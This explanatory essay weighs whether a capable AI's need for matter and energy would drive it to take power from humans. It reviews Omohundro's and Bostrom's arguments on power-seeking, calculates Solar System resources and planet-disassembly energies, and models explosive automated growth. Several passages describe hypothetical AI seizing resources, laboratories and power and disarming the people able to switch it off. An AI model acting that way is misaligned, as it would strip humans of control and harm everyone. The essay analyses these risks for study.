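# Would AI run short of matter? Resources in the Solar System and arguments about AI takeover

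## The argument that there is enough for everyone

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, without human consent. None has happened, and people who study the possibility disagree widely about how likely it is. Part of their disagreement is about resources. Some expect that a very capable AI would want the matter and energy that humans depend on, and would take them. Others reply that Earth is a tiny part of the Solar System, so an AI able to leave the planet would find nearly everything it could use elsewhere and have no reason to fight us for the rest.

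*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the worry about AI takeover into six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as strategy and engineering, and that make plans based on an accurate understanding of what power would gain them; (2) people will have strong incentives to build such systems; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems in use will seek power and do great damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six are true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

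Carlsmith hypothesizes that an AI agent good enough at planning would by default have a reason to get and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Matter and energy are the most tangible form such power could take.

### Why an AI might want matter and energy

The classic example is a chess-playing robot. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that even this machine would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reasons that if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help, then the robot should get more resources. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so acquiring both becomes a subgoal even though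 nobody programmed it in. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains that the robot might break into computers or rob banks to get these resources, since nothing in its goal counts against theft.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). He argues that having more of these helps with almost any goal, and that a system has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. He calls tendencies like seeking resources "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

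In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalizes the argument about the chess robot and defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to seek some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, because these would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. His wording is fairly guarded, and he leaves open how any particular agent would pursue these means. He also avoids the word "drive", because nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one serves almost any aim a citizen might have.

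Bostrom sees no good reason to assume that a superintelligence (an AI far better at reasoning than any human) with no one to impress would stop at a modest amount of resources, such as enough computers to run its own mind. With mature technology, it could turn raw matter and energy into faster or longer thinking, additional minds, backup systems or defences, and such projects could easily consume more than one planet's worth. Collecting more would also become easier, because an AI that built one self-reproducing probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the material it finds, could leave the rest of the work to the copies. Further matter could then be worth collecting even with steeply declining returns. Bostrom applies this even to an AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet, since it could use distant matter to build computers that work out how to run the planet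 and defences to protect it.

He limits the claim, saying that an agent without cheap space technology may not find expansion worthwhile, and that competition among several agents of similar power complicates the strategic reasoning in ways we do not yet understand.

An AI with purely digital interests would still need hardware. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to human mining. People have no inborn feeling for what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig giant pits because they want things made from metal.

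Human bodies are also matter that an AI could use. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He means an indifferent AI, whose goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. In a later version, which Caplan (2016) quoted in order to answer it, the AI wants paperclips, and by leaving you alive it would forgo the paperclips it could have made from your atoms. Bostrom makes the same point in a footnote, writing that humans "might constitute potential threats" and "certainly constitute physical resources". The idea has since appeared in the literature on space. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), a paper about alien machines that might be near us, warns that a superintelligence acting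 in the physical world could threaten humanity "as a competitor for physical resources".

### The answer from abundance

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, accepts that AIs will want resources and expects this to lead them away from Earth. In his keynote to the 2017 AI for Good Global Summit, quoted in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said that most resources are "not in our thin film of biosphere but out there in space", that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth, and that AIs will cover the entire galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. In a Guardian interview summarised by Axios, he put it at a couple of million years. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) again predicted that AIs that set their own goals will go beyond "our little tiny biosphere" to where the matter and energy are, in order to build more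 robots, more AIs and self-replicating factories.

This forecast is about where AIs will go, which is a separate question from whether humans would be safe, but Schmidhuber has at least once moved from the first to the second. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he says that most resources lie outside the biosphere, goes on to the colonisation of the Milky Way, and concludes "I'm not worried at all". But just before that he calls the process amazing, wonderful and exciting, so he may be calm as much because he admires it as because he expects AIs to leave humans alone.

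Schmidhuber has other reasons for optimism about human safety. One is the claim in the headline of Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence*. He finds this indifference reassuring, though it alarms Yudkowsky. He also expects superintelligent AIs to be fascinated by their own origins and to protect life for that reason, according to the notes to a podcast interview on VoiceRank. His written answers in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* are much less reassuring. He expects users to give self-improving AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones, and he expects the laws of physics and the availability of physical resources to determine which of those AIs multiply and dominate. Schmidhuber is therefore firm that AIs will expand, but his views on human safety are rather mixed.

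A plainer claim circulates among effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. In 2024 Yudkowsky replied on Twitter to one of their posts. As he paraphrases it, superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. By his account the post also rejected the hope of building an AI that cares about humans, which left size to do all the work. The paraphrase is an opponent's, but it isolates a single step that other statements bury among several. (His reply, in brief, is that a billionaire doesn't hand over even a trivial sum for a purpose that isn't his own.)

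### Three arguments, premise by premise

The size of the Solar System can figure in at least three arguments, and people slide between them easily. Argument A concerns what AI could do:

1. The Solar System holds far more matter and energy than Earth does.
2. Advanced AI could reach most of it and put it to use.
3. Therefore AI could expand enormously.

Argument B is the abundance argument, the one that Yudkowsky attributes to the accelerationists:

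1. The Solar System holds far more matter and energy than Earth does.
2. Advanced AI could reach most of it and put it to use.
3. An AI with that much available elsewhere would have no reason to take the small share on which humans live.
4. It would have no other reason to take power from humans.
5. Therefore AI would leave humans alone.

The fourth premise of B is easy to leave out. Without it, we could conclude at most that AI would not take our matter. Takeover is a seizure of power, and an AI might want power for reasons unrelated to matter.

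A and B share their first two premises, but A concludes what an AI could do, while B concludes how it would treat us. Getting from the first conclusion to the second requires a premise about the AI's motives. Instrumental convergence implies that an AI with almost any goal would have a motive to expand, because it would have some use for more resources, but this does not by itself give it a motive to spare anyone.

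Omohundro shows that a person can accept A and reject B. He writes that AI systems will be motivated to explore space because most resources are there, and that they will try to reach each region first because the first to arrive can keep others from using its resources. But he expects the same systems to also pursue resources that already belong to someone, whether by trade or by "theft, domination, or murder". On his account, then, the abundance of resources in space does not protect people on Earth. Someone who defends B has to explain why an AI would seek resources in space but not try to acquire those that already have owners.

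Argument C uses some terms from economics, which a bakery can illustrate. The baker has one oven, and the mill next door gives away as much flour as she can carry. The flour in her storeroom is a stock, a fixed amount in kilograms. Her oven produces 40 loaves an hour, which is a flow, an amount per unit of time. The matter in the Solar System is likewise a stock, and sunlight is a flow. The oven is her binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output now, so that more of any other input adds little. Marginal value is how much better one more unit of something would serve the goal. If she wants to bake as much bread as she can, one more sack of flour has a marginal value of about zero, while a second oven would be worth another 40 loaves an hour.

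If the baker buys enough ovens, her own labour becomes the constraint, and another oven would sit idle like the flour. Omohundro applies the same reasoning to machines and calls it the "resource balance principle". A rational system would shift resources towards whichever of its parts contributes most at the margin, and would stop once the last unit contributed equally everywhere. It would not pile up matter for its own sake.

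The bakery also has recipes. A recipe is an idea in the economist's sense, a design that any number of users can apply at once without using it up. One good recipe would serve every bakery in the country, and no quantity of flour will produce one. With that in hand, Argument C runs:

1. When one input is the binding constraint, more of any other input adds little.
2. For an advanced AI the binding constraint would be ideas, or goals worth spending matter on, and not matter itself.
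3. An agent has little reason to fight for something that would add little to its goal.
4. Therefore hunger for matter is a poor reason to predict takeover.

Most of the dispute over C will be about its second premise, which contains two proposals. The AI could be short of ideas or short of goals, and either would be enough for C. An AI short of ideas has goals it can't reach until it finds better designs, and when it finds one, it may suddenly need much more matter. An AI short of goals has already done everything it cares about, or everything that more matter would help with, and a new discovery wouldn't necessarily change that.

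Bostrom agrees with part of this. He writes that the value of resources depends on their uses, which depend on the available technology. He draws the opposite conclusion because he is thinking of mature technology, which could process matter to serve almost any goal. A defender of C can accept his premise and ask how long an AI would take to reach that maturity. Schmidhuber has named different limits on an AI that improves itself, and Der Spiegel (2026) quotes him as saying that the only ones are the speed of light and the available computing power.

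C can be true while B is false. Suppose an AI can reach far more matter than it has designs for. Taking farmland and rivers would barely advance its goal, so C would be right that a need for matter is a poor reason to expect it to attack. But the AI might still seize the laboratories and computers that could give it better designs, or disarm the humans who could switch it off. Humans would then lose power even though the Solar System had plenty of matter to spare. The reverse is also possible. An AI might lack only matter and still leave Earth alone, because it could mine asteroids without meeting resistance.

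## How much matter and energy the Solar System holds

The Solar System holds far more matter and energy than Earth. Whether advanced AI could reach and use most of it is much less certain, and depends a lot on how far the AI has expanded.

Most of the figures in the table below come from two works. *Giant planet interiors and atmospheres* (Helled and Howard, 2024) reviews what astronomers know about the four outer planets, and *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives Mercury's mass and the Sun's power output. The asteroid belt's mass comes from *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, who took it from Wikipedia.

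| | Amount | Multiple of Earth's | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Sun | 1.99 × 10³⁰ kg | 333,000 | standard value |
| Jupiter | 1.898 × 10²⁷ kg | 318 | Helled and Howard |
| Saturn | 5.68 × 10²⁶ kg | 95 | Helled and Howard |
| Uranus and Neptune together | 1.89 × 10²⁶ kg | 32 | Helled and Howard |
| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg | 1 | Jupiter's mass divided by 318 |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ kg | 0.055 | Armstrong and Sandberg |
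| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 0.0004 | thequantummilkman |
| All human bodies | 4 × 10¹¹ kg | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8 billion people at 50 kg each |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 2.2 billion | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 1 | Sun's output, Earth's size and distance |

The asteroid belt has about six billion times the mass of all human bodies, so our atoms would add almost nothing to an AI's stock of matter. Earth has only about 1/450 of the mass of all the planets, but slightly more than half the mass of the four rocky ones (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars). Its share of the matter available to an AI therefore depends on whether the AI could use the four giant planets, especially Jupiter, which has more mass than all the other planets combined.

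### What Jupiter is made of

Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium. Astronomers call everything heavier than helium a "heavy element", including carbon, oxygen and iron. In the models that Helled and Howard review, Jupiter contains 18 to 45 Earth masses of heavy elements, or 6% to 14% of the planet's mass, though they also mention one model with only 7.5 to 10.1. Some newer models are near the top of the range. The best fit in *Simultaneous Evolutionary Fits for Jupiter and Saturn Incorporating Fuzzy Cores* (2024) has 42.5 Earth masses, and those in *The Evolution of Jupiter and Saturn* (2025) need 38 to 44.25, depending on how readily the planet's layers mix. The estimates differ because researchers infer the interior from Jupiter's size, gravity and atmosphere, and many interiors fit the same measurements.

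Even 18 Earth masses is about nine times the mass of all the rocky planets combined. But nobody knows how much of it is rock and metal and how much is ices, the planetary scientists' term for water, ammonia and methane in any state. Alkali metals such as sodium come from rock, so their abundance would help indicate how much rock there is. *Juno Microwave Observations Reveal Jupiter's Deep Alkali-Chlorine Relation* (2026) uses measurements from the Juno spacecraft to look for them, but these constrain only the combination of alkali metals and chlorine, and the inventory of Jupiter's elements is still incomplete.

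The difference between rock and ice matters because machines need particular elements. Chips need silicon, copper and small amounts of many other elements. Motors, frames and launchers need metals such as iron and aluminium, and the solar collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would consist mainly of iron. Carbon from methane would be useful too. You can't build a computer from hydrogen and helium alone, though hydrogen is an ingredient of plastics and helium is a good coolant.

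The heavy elements are also thinly spread. In the model of Jupiter in *Formation and Evolution Simulations of Saturn, Including Composition Gradients and Helium Immiscibility* (2025), they make up about 20% of the mass near the centre but only about 2% in the outer half of the planet's mass. A mining machine in that outer half would have to process 50 tonnes to get one tonne of anything heavier than helium. Jupiter also has no solid surface for the machine to stand on. Any rock forms clouds deep below the region that instruments can observe, according to *Formation of Water-rich Giant Planet Satellites at Decretion Disk Ice Lines* (2026), and the centre is at 20,000 to 35,000 K in the models that Helled and Howard discuss. Jupiter's four largest moons have at most about 1% as much heavy material as the planet, but they are solid and their gravity is weak, so an AI that reached Jupiter would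 do better to start with them.

Hydrogen could still be valuable as fuel. Fusing all of Jupiter's hydrogen into helium would release roughly as much energy as the Sun gives out in 70 million years. But ordinary hydrogen is extremely hard to fuse outside a star, and the fusion rockets that Armstrong and Sandberg consider burn deuterium and tritium, which are much rarer forms of hydrogen. An AI with very advanced reactors might want Jupiter for fuel, while one just starting to expand could collect sunlight instead.

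### The energy needed to take a planet apart

Pulling a body apart against its own gravity also takes energy, called its gravitational binding energy. For a planet, we can calculate this by imagining that we remove it one thin layer at a time. Lifting one kilogram from the surface of a ball of mass m and radius r to a great distance takes Gm/r joules, where G is the gravitational constant. Each layer removed leaves a smaller and lighter ball, so the next kilogram takes less energy. If the planet has the same density throughout, the total for all the layers is 3GM²/5R, where M and R are its original mass and radius. The average kilogram therefore takes three-fifths as much energy as the first one.

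For Mercury, with a radius of 2,440 km, this gives 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives out that much in 79 minutes.

| | Binding energy | Time in which the Sun gives out as much | Average per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 79 minutes | 5.4 million J |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² J | just under a week | 38 million J |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ J | about 170 years | 1.1 billion J |

Lifting a kilogram of material off Jupiter takes about 200 times as much energy as lifting one off Mercury, because the energy per kilogram rises with the planet's mass divided by its radius, and Jupiter has 5,700 times the mass of Mercury but only 29 times the radius. If an AI wanted only the heavy elements but had to lift the hydrogen and helium as well, each useful kilogram would take 1,400 to 3,500 times as much energy as one from Mercury. Real planets are denser towards the middle, so the formula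 gives somewhat low values. For Jupiter, the shortfall is about a quarter in the simplest model of a gas planet, which doesn't change the comparison much.

The times in the table assume that somebody already controls all of the Sun's light and wastes none of it. Humanity currently uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and at that rate Mercury would take almost three billion years. An AI that had just taken over our power stations would start at the same rate.

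An AI could also take only part of a planet. Lifting the first kilogram from Mercury's surface out of the planet's gravity would take about 9 million joules, or 2.5 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a household oven uses in an hour or two. Lifting one from Jupiter's cloud tops would take about 500 kilowatt-hours, and nearly all of that kilogram would be hydrogen and helium.

The idea of using Jupiter as building material goes back at least to 1960, when the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* that astronomers look for alien civilisations by their waste heat. He took our own Solar System as his model and counted the mass of Jupiter and the whole output of the Sun as what a species might one day exploit. He noted that industry growing at 1% a year would reach that scale in about 3,000 years. Jupiter's mass, spread in a shell at twice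 Earth's distance from the Sun, would come to about 200 grams per square centimetre. The shell would be two to three metres thick, enough for a habitat and the machinery to exploit the sunlight falling on its inner side. Dyson wanted to show that the idea "is not absurd" and that other species might have done it, not to predict that humans would.

Dyson estimated that disassembling and rearranging a planet like Jupiter would take about 10⁴⁴ ergs (10³⁷ joules), or 800 years of sunlight. His conversion into years is right, but the energy is about five times the binding energy given by the formula. Moving the material inward from Jupiter's orbit explains little of the difference, because it changes the orbital energy by only about an eighth of the binding energy. Dyson shows no calculation, but he may have rounded up or allowed for waste. A factor of five is not a serious error in a paper that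 works in orders of magnitude.

A bigger problem with his shell is that he counts hydrogen and helium as building material. Using only the heavy elements would reduce the 200 grams per square centimetre to somewhere between 10 and 24, a layer of rock less than ten centimetres thick. That is too thin for the habitat he had in mind, but far more than a machine would need to catch sunlight.

### Dismantling Mercury

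Armstrong and Sandberg ask whether a civilisation like ours could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. To supply the enormous power the launches would need, they propose a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Each collector follows its own orbit, so the swarm doesn't need the rigid structure of a solid shell.

"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes using material from Mercury, which it describes as about 70% metal and 30% silicate, to build solar collectors around the Sun. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would provide 3.92 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The paper calls this ample and expects the collectors to consist mostly of film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts.

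The work would go in a loop:

1. Machines on Mercury build one square kilometre of solar panels.
2. The panels power mining and refining, and a tenth of the energy goes to launching material into space, for instance with electromagnetic launchers.
3. Factories turn half of the material into solar collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun, which takes five years from start to finish.
4. The collectors beam their energy back to Mercury, with an overall efficiency of one third, and the extra power speeds up the mining.

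The paper describes these figures as conservative assumptions, but they make the loop extremely strong. If the first panels stayed in constant sunlight, they would launch enough material in five years for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors at the planned thickness. In the simulation, the available power rises at first in five-year steps, then gradually smooths into exponential growth. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

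The timetable leaves out the hardest part, which is developing machines that can do all this without people. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that anything that happens in nature can eventually happen under human control, and that any task people can perform can be automated. They consider self-copying machines and AI plausible within the next few millennia, and the 31 years begin only once such machines are at work on Mercury. They also list difficulties that the simulation ignores. Mercury's surface has less iron than its core, so the first collectors might need other materials, and it is unclear how to keep the core cool enough to mine.

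Heat is a more general difficulty, and thequantummilkman argues that it makes the timetable unworkable. Towards the end of the process, a large fraction of the Sun's output would reach Mercury, and most of the energy not used to lift material would become heat. If the Sun's entire output turned into heat there, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away, while the most heat-resistant known materials melt at around 4,000 K. The planet could not store the heat for long either, because at full power all of Mercury would warm by more than one degree per second.

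Dismantling Mercury would take longer if its surface had to stay cooler, because a cooler surface radiates heat more slowly. If the machinery can't run above 2,000 K, roughly the melting point of iron and many rocks, and lifting produces only as much heat as useful work, the dismantling would take about 850 years. If nine-tenths of the energy became heat, as it might under the original assumptions, it would take several thousand years. This is textbook physics, and it is a good reason to reject 31 years as an estimate for the whole planet.

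But an AI wouldn't need the whole planet to capture the sunlight. Iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, covering the same sphere, would have a mass of about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg, which is a thousandth of Mercury's mass or a seventh of the asteroid belt's. Struts and equipment for converting the light would add more mass, perhaps several times as much. Lifting a thousandth of Mercury takes only about eight seconds' worth of the Sun's output, and at 2,000 K the planet could radiate away the resulting heat in less than two years. The heat objection therefore rules out the plan to use up Mercury, but it is a much weaker argument against building a swarm.

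thequantummilkman suggests switching to asteroids once Mercury gets too hot. Asteroids are small and scattered, so they have far more surface per kilogram from which to radiate heat, and their gravity is weak. Taking apart Ceres, the largest, would take about 80,000 joules per kilogram, a seventieth as much as Mercury. But asteroids are farther from the Sun, and a collector in the asteroid belt gets about a fiftieth as much sunlight as one of the same size near Mercury.

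Early in its expansion, an AI could use matter from the asteroids, the smaller moons, the outer layers of Mercury and the crust of Earth, where its first factories would already be standing. Together these hold a minute fraction of Jupiter's mass, but the film for a complete Dyson swarm would need less than a five-millionth of Jupiter's mass. Jupiter's 318 Earth masses are a poor measure of what an AI would have to work with at this stage, because they are mostly gas at the bottom of the deepest gravity well of any planet. The AI could lift that gas in bulk only after it had captured a large part of the Sun's output elsewhere.

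### Mining the Sun

The Sun has more than 99% of the Solar System's mass, and a little over 1% of the Sun's mass is elements heavier than helium. That is about 4,500 Earth masses, ten times the mass of all the planets combined. Some people have therefore proposed mining the Sun, which they call star lifting. Machines near the Sun would heat patches of its surface to drive off gas, then use strong magnetic fields to steer the gas to places where it could cool.

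One reason to remove matter from the Sun is to use the material, and another is to make the Sun last longer. Light stars burn their hydrogen much more slowly than heavy ones, so if we removed two-thirds of the Sun's mass, the rest could shine dimly for trillions of years. The hydrogen we removed would be available as fuel.

Lifting gas out of the Sun takes about 190 billion joules per kilogram, some 21,000 times as much as lifting material from the surface of Mercury. If the Sun's whole output went into lifting its own gas, with no losses, it would raise about a fifth of Mercury's mass each year and one Earth mass in 95 years. Nearly all of this gas would be hydrogen and helium. To collect one Earth mass of heavier elements, machines would have to lift about 75 Earth masses of gas, which would take around 7,000 years unless they recovered some energy by letting the unwanted gas fall back.

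Taking the entire Sun apart would require about 19 million years of its energy output, by the uniform-sphere formula. The Sun's dense centre makes the true binding energy higher, though the heat already inside would supply about half of it. To finish within 10,000 years, an AI would need roughly 2,000 times the Sun's power output, and would presumably have to get it by fusing the lifted hydrogen in its own reactors. Even a modest start would require a nearly complete Dyson swarm, so the Sun's matter would become available only to an AI that had already used the asteroids or Mercury.

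## How fast growth would use it up, and what would run short first

At today's pace of building, the asteroid belt alone could supply humanity with material for about 80 million years. If the total mass of human-made objects doubled every year, we would use up the belt in about 21 years. Whether the Solar System has plenty of matter therefore depends at least as much on the growth rate as on the amount of matter available.

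### Counting the doublings

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues estimate in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020) that human-made objects had a total mass of about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg in 2020, roughly the dry mass of all living things. They counted solid objects still in use, mostly concrete and gravel in buildings and roads, and left out rubbish, demolished buildings and the rock that miners dig up and discard. The total had doubled about every 20 years over the previous century and was growing by 30 billion tonnes a year.

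Earth has about 5.4 billion times that mass, a little more than 2³² times, so human-made objects would have as much mass as the planet after about 32 doublings. We can count doublings of energy use in the same way, starting from the 18 trillion watts that humanity uses today (Murphy, *Limits to economic growth*).

| What growth would use up | Doublings from today | At one doubling a year | At one doubling in 20 years |
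|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the asteroid belt | 21 | 21 years | 420 years |
| Mass of Mercury | 28 | 28 years | 560 years |
| Mass of Earth | 32 | 32 years | 650 years |
| Mass of Jupiter | 41 | 41 years | 810 years |
| Mass of the Sun | 51 | 51 years | 1,010 years |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 13 | 13 years | 260 years |
| The Sun's total output | 44 | 44 years | 890 years |

These numbers barely depend on the starting point. Concrete is of little use to a robot factory, so perhaps only a thousandth of what we have built should count, but that would add only ten doublings. Having more matter to use would also add little time. If an economy doubled every year until it had used up Jupiter, all the other planets together would keep it going for about six more months.

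That economy would use nearly all of the matter near the end of its growth. Ten years before it ran out of Jupiter, it would have used only a thousandth of the planet. An AI could therefore have plenty of matter for most of its growth and then run short within a few doublings.

The table assumes a constant doubling time, which may not hold. Murphy similarly calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, close to the historical rate, we would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years and that of every star in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. We could not reach all those stars in time, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. He argues that exponential growth has to stop, and he expects energy use on Earth to stop growing much sooner than these dates.

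Elvis, an astronomer, and Milligan, a philosopher, argue in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) that as long as growth is exponential, humanity should use at most one eighth of the Solar System's usable material and leave the rest as wilderness, so that it can stop in time. They exclude the Sun from the total, and would also exclude Jupiter if its gravity makes the material too hard to extract.

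They chose an eighth because use would have to double only three more times to reach everything. Their main example is iron. One eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. If demand grew by 3.5% a year, as it has since the early Industrial Revolution, we would reach that eighth in about 400 years and then have 60 years to stop growing. Adding up the iron year by year from today's mining gives about 420 years, which supports their estimate. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may have ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but this would add only about 60 years.

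Elvis and Milligan worry that people are bad at judging this kind of growth. They cite the two dozen rabbits that settlers released in Australia in 1859, which they say became 22 million within six years. With one doubling a year, the 60 years of warning would shrink to three. That would leave humans very little time to notice that an AI's expansion was nearing a limit, agree on what to do and stop it, even if they still could.

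### What AI is short of today

AI hardware is already growing much faster than the rest of the economy. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US computing capacity for AI more than tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, a doubling time of less than eight months.

This growth uses hardly any matter. A server with eight AI chips weighs about 130 kg and draws about 12 kilowatts. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, could therefore run about 83,000 of them. Together they would weigh about 11,000 tonnes, which is as much as humanity adds to its stock of objects every eleven seconds.

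The shortages are in things that take time to build, such as power stations, grid connections, chip factories and memory. People disagree about which of these matters most. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), by the researcher Damon Binder, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, and several readers commented that he had underrated chips. One thought that semiconductors would soon hold AI back more than energy or money. Another gave memory as an example of what happens when demand outruns supply. A third said that the most advanced chips, which are printed using extreme ultraviolet light, may be much harder to scale up than ordinary ones. Binder answered that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy would need, but conceded that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Blog comments are weak evidence, but nobody in this exchange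 thought that AI was short of silicon or copper as such.

Google and SpaceX, which acquired the AI company xAI in 2026, already plan to put AI data centres in orbit for solar power. A square metre facing the Sun above the atmosphere receives about 1,360 watts, compared with an average of about 200 at a sunny site on the ground, where there are nights and clouds.

The usual objection to data centres in orbit is cooling, because there is no air or water to carry heat away and they have to radiate it. A square metre of flat panel at 50°C radiates about 1,200 watts from its two sides combined, so a gigawatt data centre would need at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiator. That is far larger than anything now in orbit, but the same data centre would need almost 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. If the panels are affordable, the radiators may be too.

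Cost seems to me the better objection to putting data centres in orbit. In Binder's model, electricity takes 3.8% of a data centre's revenue, so even free power would save little, and the operator would have to pay for launches and find a way to replace broken chips. Orbit makes more sense if the problem on the ground is getting a grid connection, but the satellites would still need chips and memory, which are already in short supply.

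### An economy that builds its own workers

A fully automated economy would have different limits. Today, there is no point in building twice as many factories without people to work in them. If robots could do the work, factories could make the robots as well as the machines, and the whole system could copy itself.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen in three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, for instance by watching through their phone cameras and advising them in real time. The note estimates that better workers, better-run firms and people moving from office jobs into manual ones could together raise physical output about tenfold. Once human labour reached its limits, robots would gradually take over until they could run factories and build more robots without help. In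 the last stage, very small machines would build things at the scale of atoms. These machines could multiply faster because small things take less time to make.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast the first self-copying robots would double. US manufacturing produces value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, so it would need two years to pay for a copy of itself, or less if AI ran it better and around the clock. Alternatively, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but the robots would also have to build new factories, and building them quickly is expensive. Both methods give a doubling time of about a year. For the final stage, they use animals as a guide. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think that machines might eventually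 double in days or weeks.

Binder (2026) makes a more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and argues that it could operate robots too. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and data on the machines and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. He then replaces the human workers with robots and computers, and asks how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

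We can see how this works with an economy that makes only steel. Suppose that for every 100 tonnes it produces in a year, it uses up 50 tonnes as material and 10 tonnes to replace worn-out equipment, and that this production requires 50 tonnes of equipment. The remaining 40 tonnes can become new equipment, so the economy grows at a rate of 40/50, or 0.8 per year, and doubles in about ten months. In symbols,

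g = (1 − a − d) / k

where g is the growth rate, and a, d and k are the material, the replacements and the equipment needed per unit of yearly output. With 400 industries, these three numbers become tables A, D and K, and x is the list of what each industry produces. The equation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

which says that everything the economy makes goes into materials, replacements or new capital. The highest g that all the industries can sustain together is called the von Neumann growth rate. Solving for it also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest, and in Binder's results this is heavy on machinery and metals and has very few shops.

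Binder finds a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. This allows for construction delays and costlier mining. If people consumed half of the output, the doubling time would be about 20 months. Growth at this pace would take several years to get started, because today's economy makes too few machine tools. He expects electricity production to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

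All of this assumes 2017 production methods, which industries designed around expensive human labour. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder redesigns those methods using only technology that exists or once existed. He removes offices and driver's cabs, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brings back some older methods that needed more workers but less equipment. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

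It falls no further partly because of construction delays, which matter more as growth speeds up. If new equipment takes τ years to start working, and without delay the economy would grow at a rate m, then its actual growth rate is the g that satisfies

g = m·e^(−gτ)

With a three-month delay, an economy with m = 1 grows at 0.82 per year. Making its equipment ten times as productive raises the growth rate only to about 3.8 per year, because a faster-growing economy loses more from having capital tied up in half-built factories.

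Many economists expect much slower growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, discusses a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They estimate that AI will raise output by about 4% by 2040 and suggest that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. They expect "weak links" in production, tasks that remain slow and hold up everything else. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task, which would be hard if it were, say, repairing the machines that print chips.

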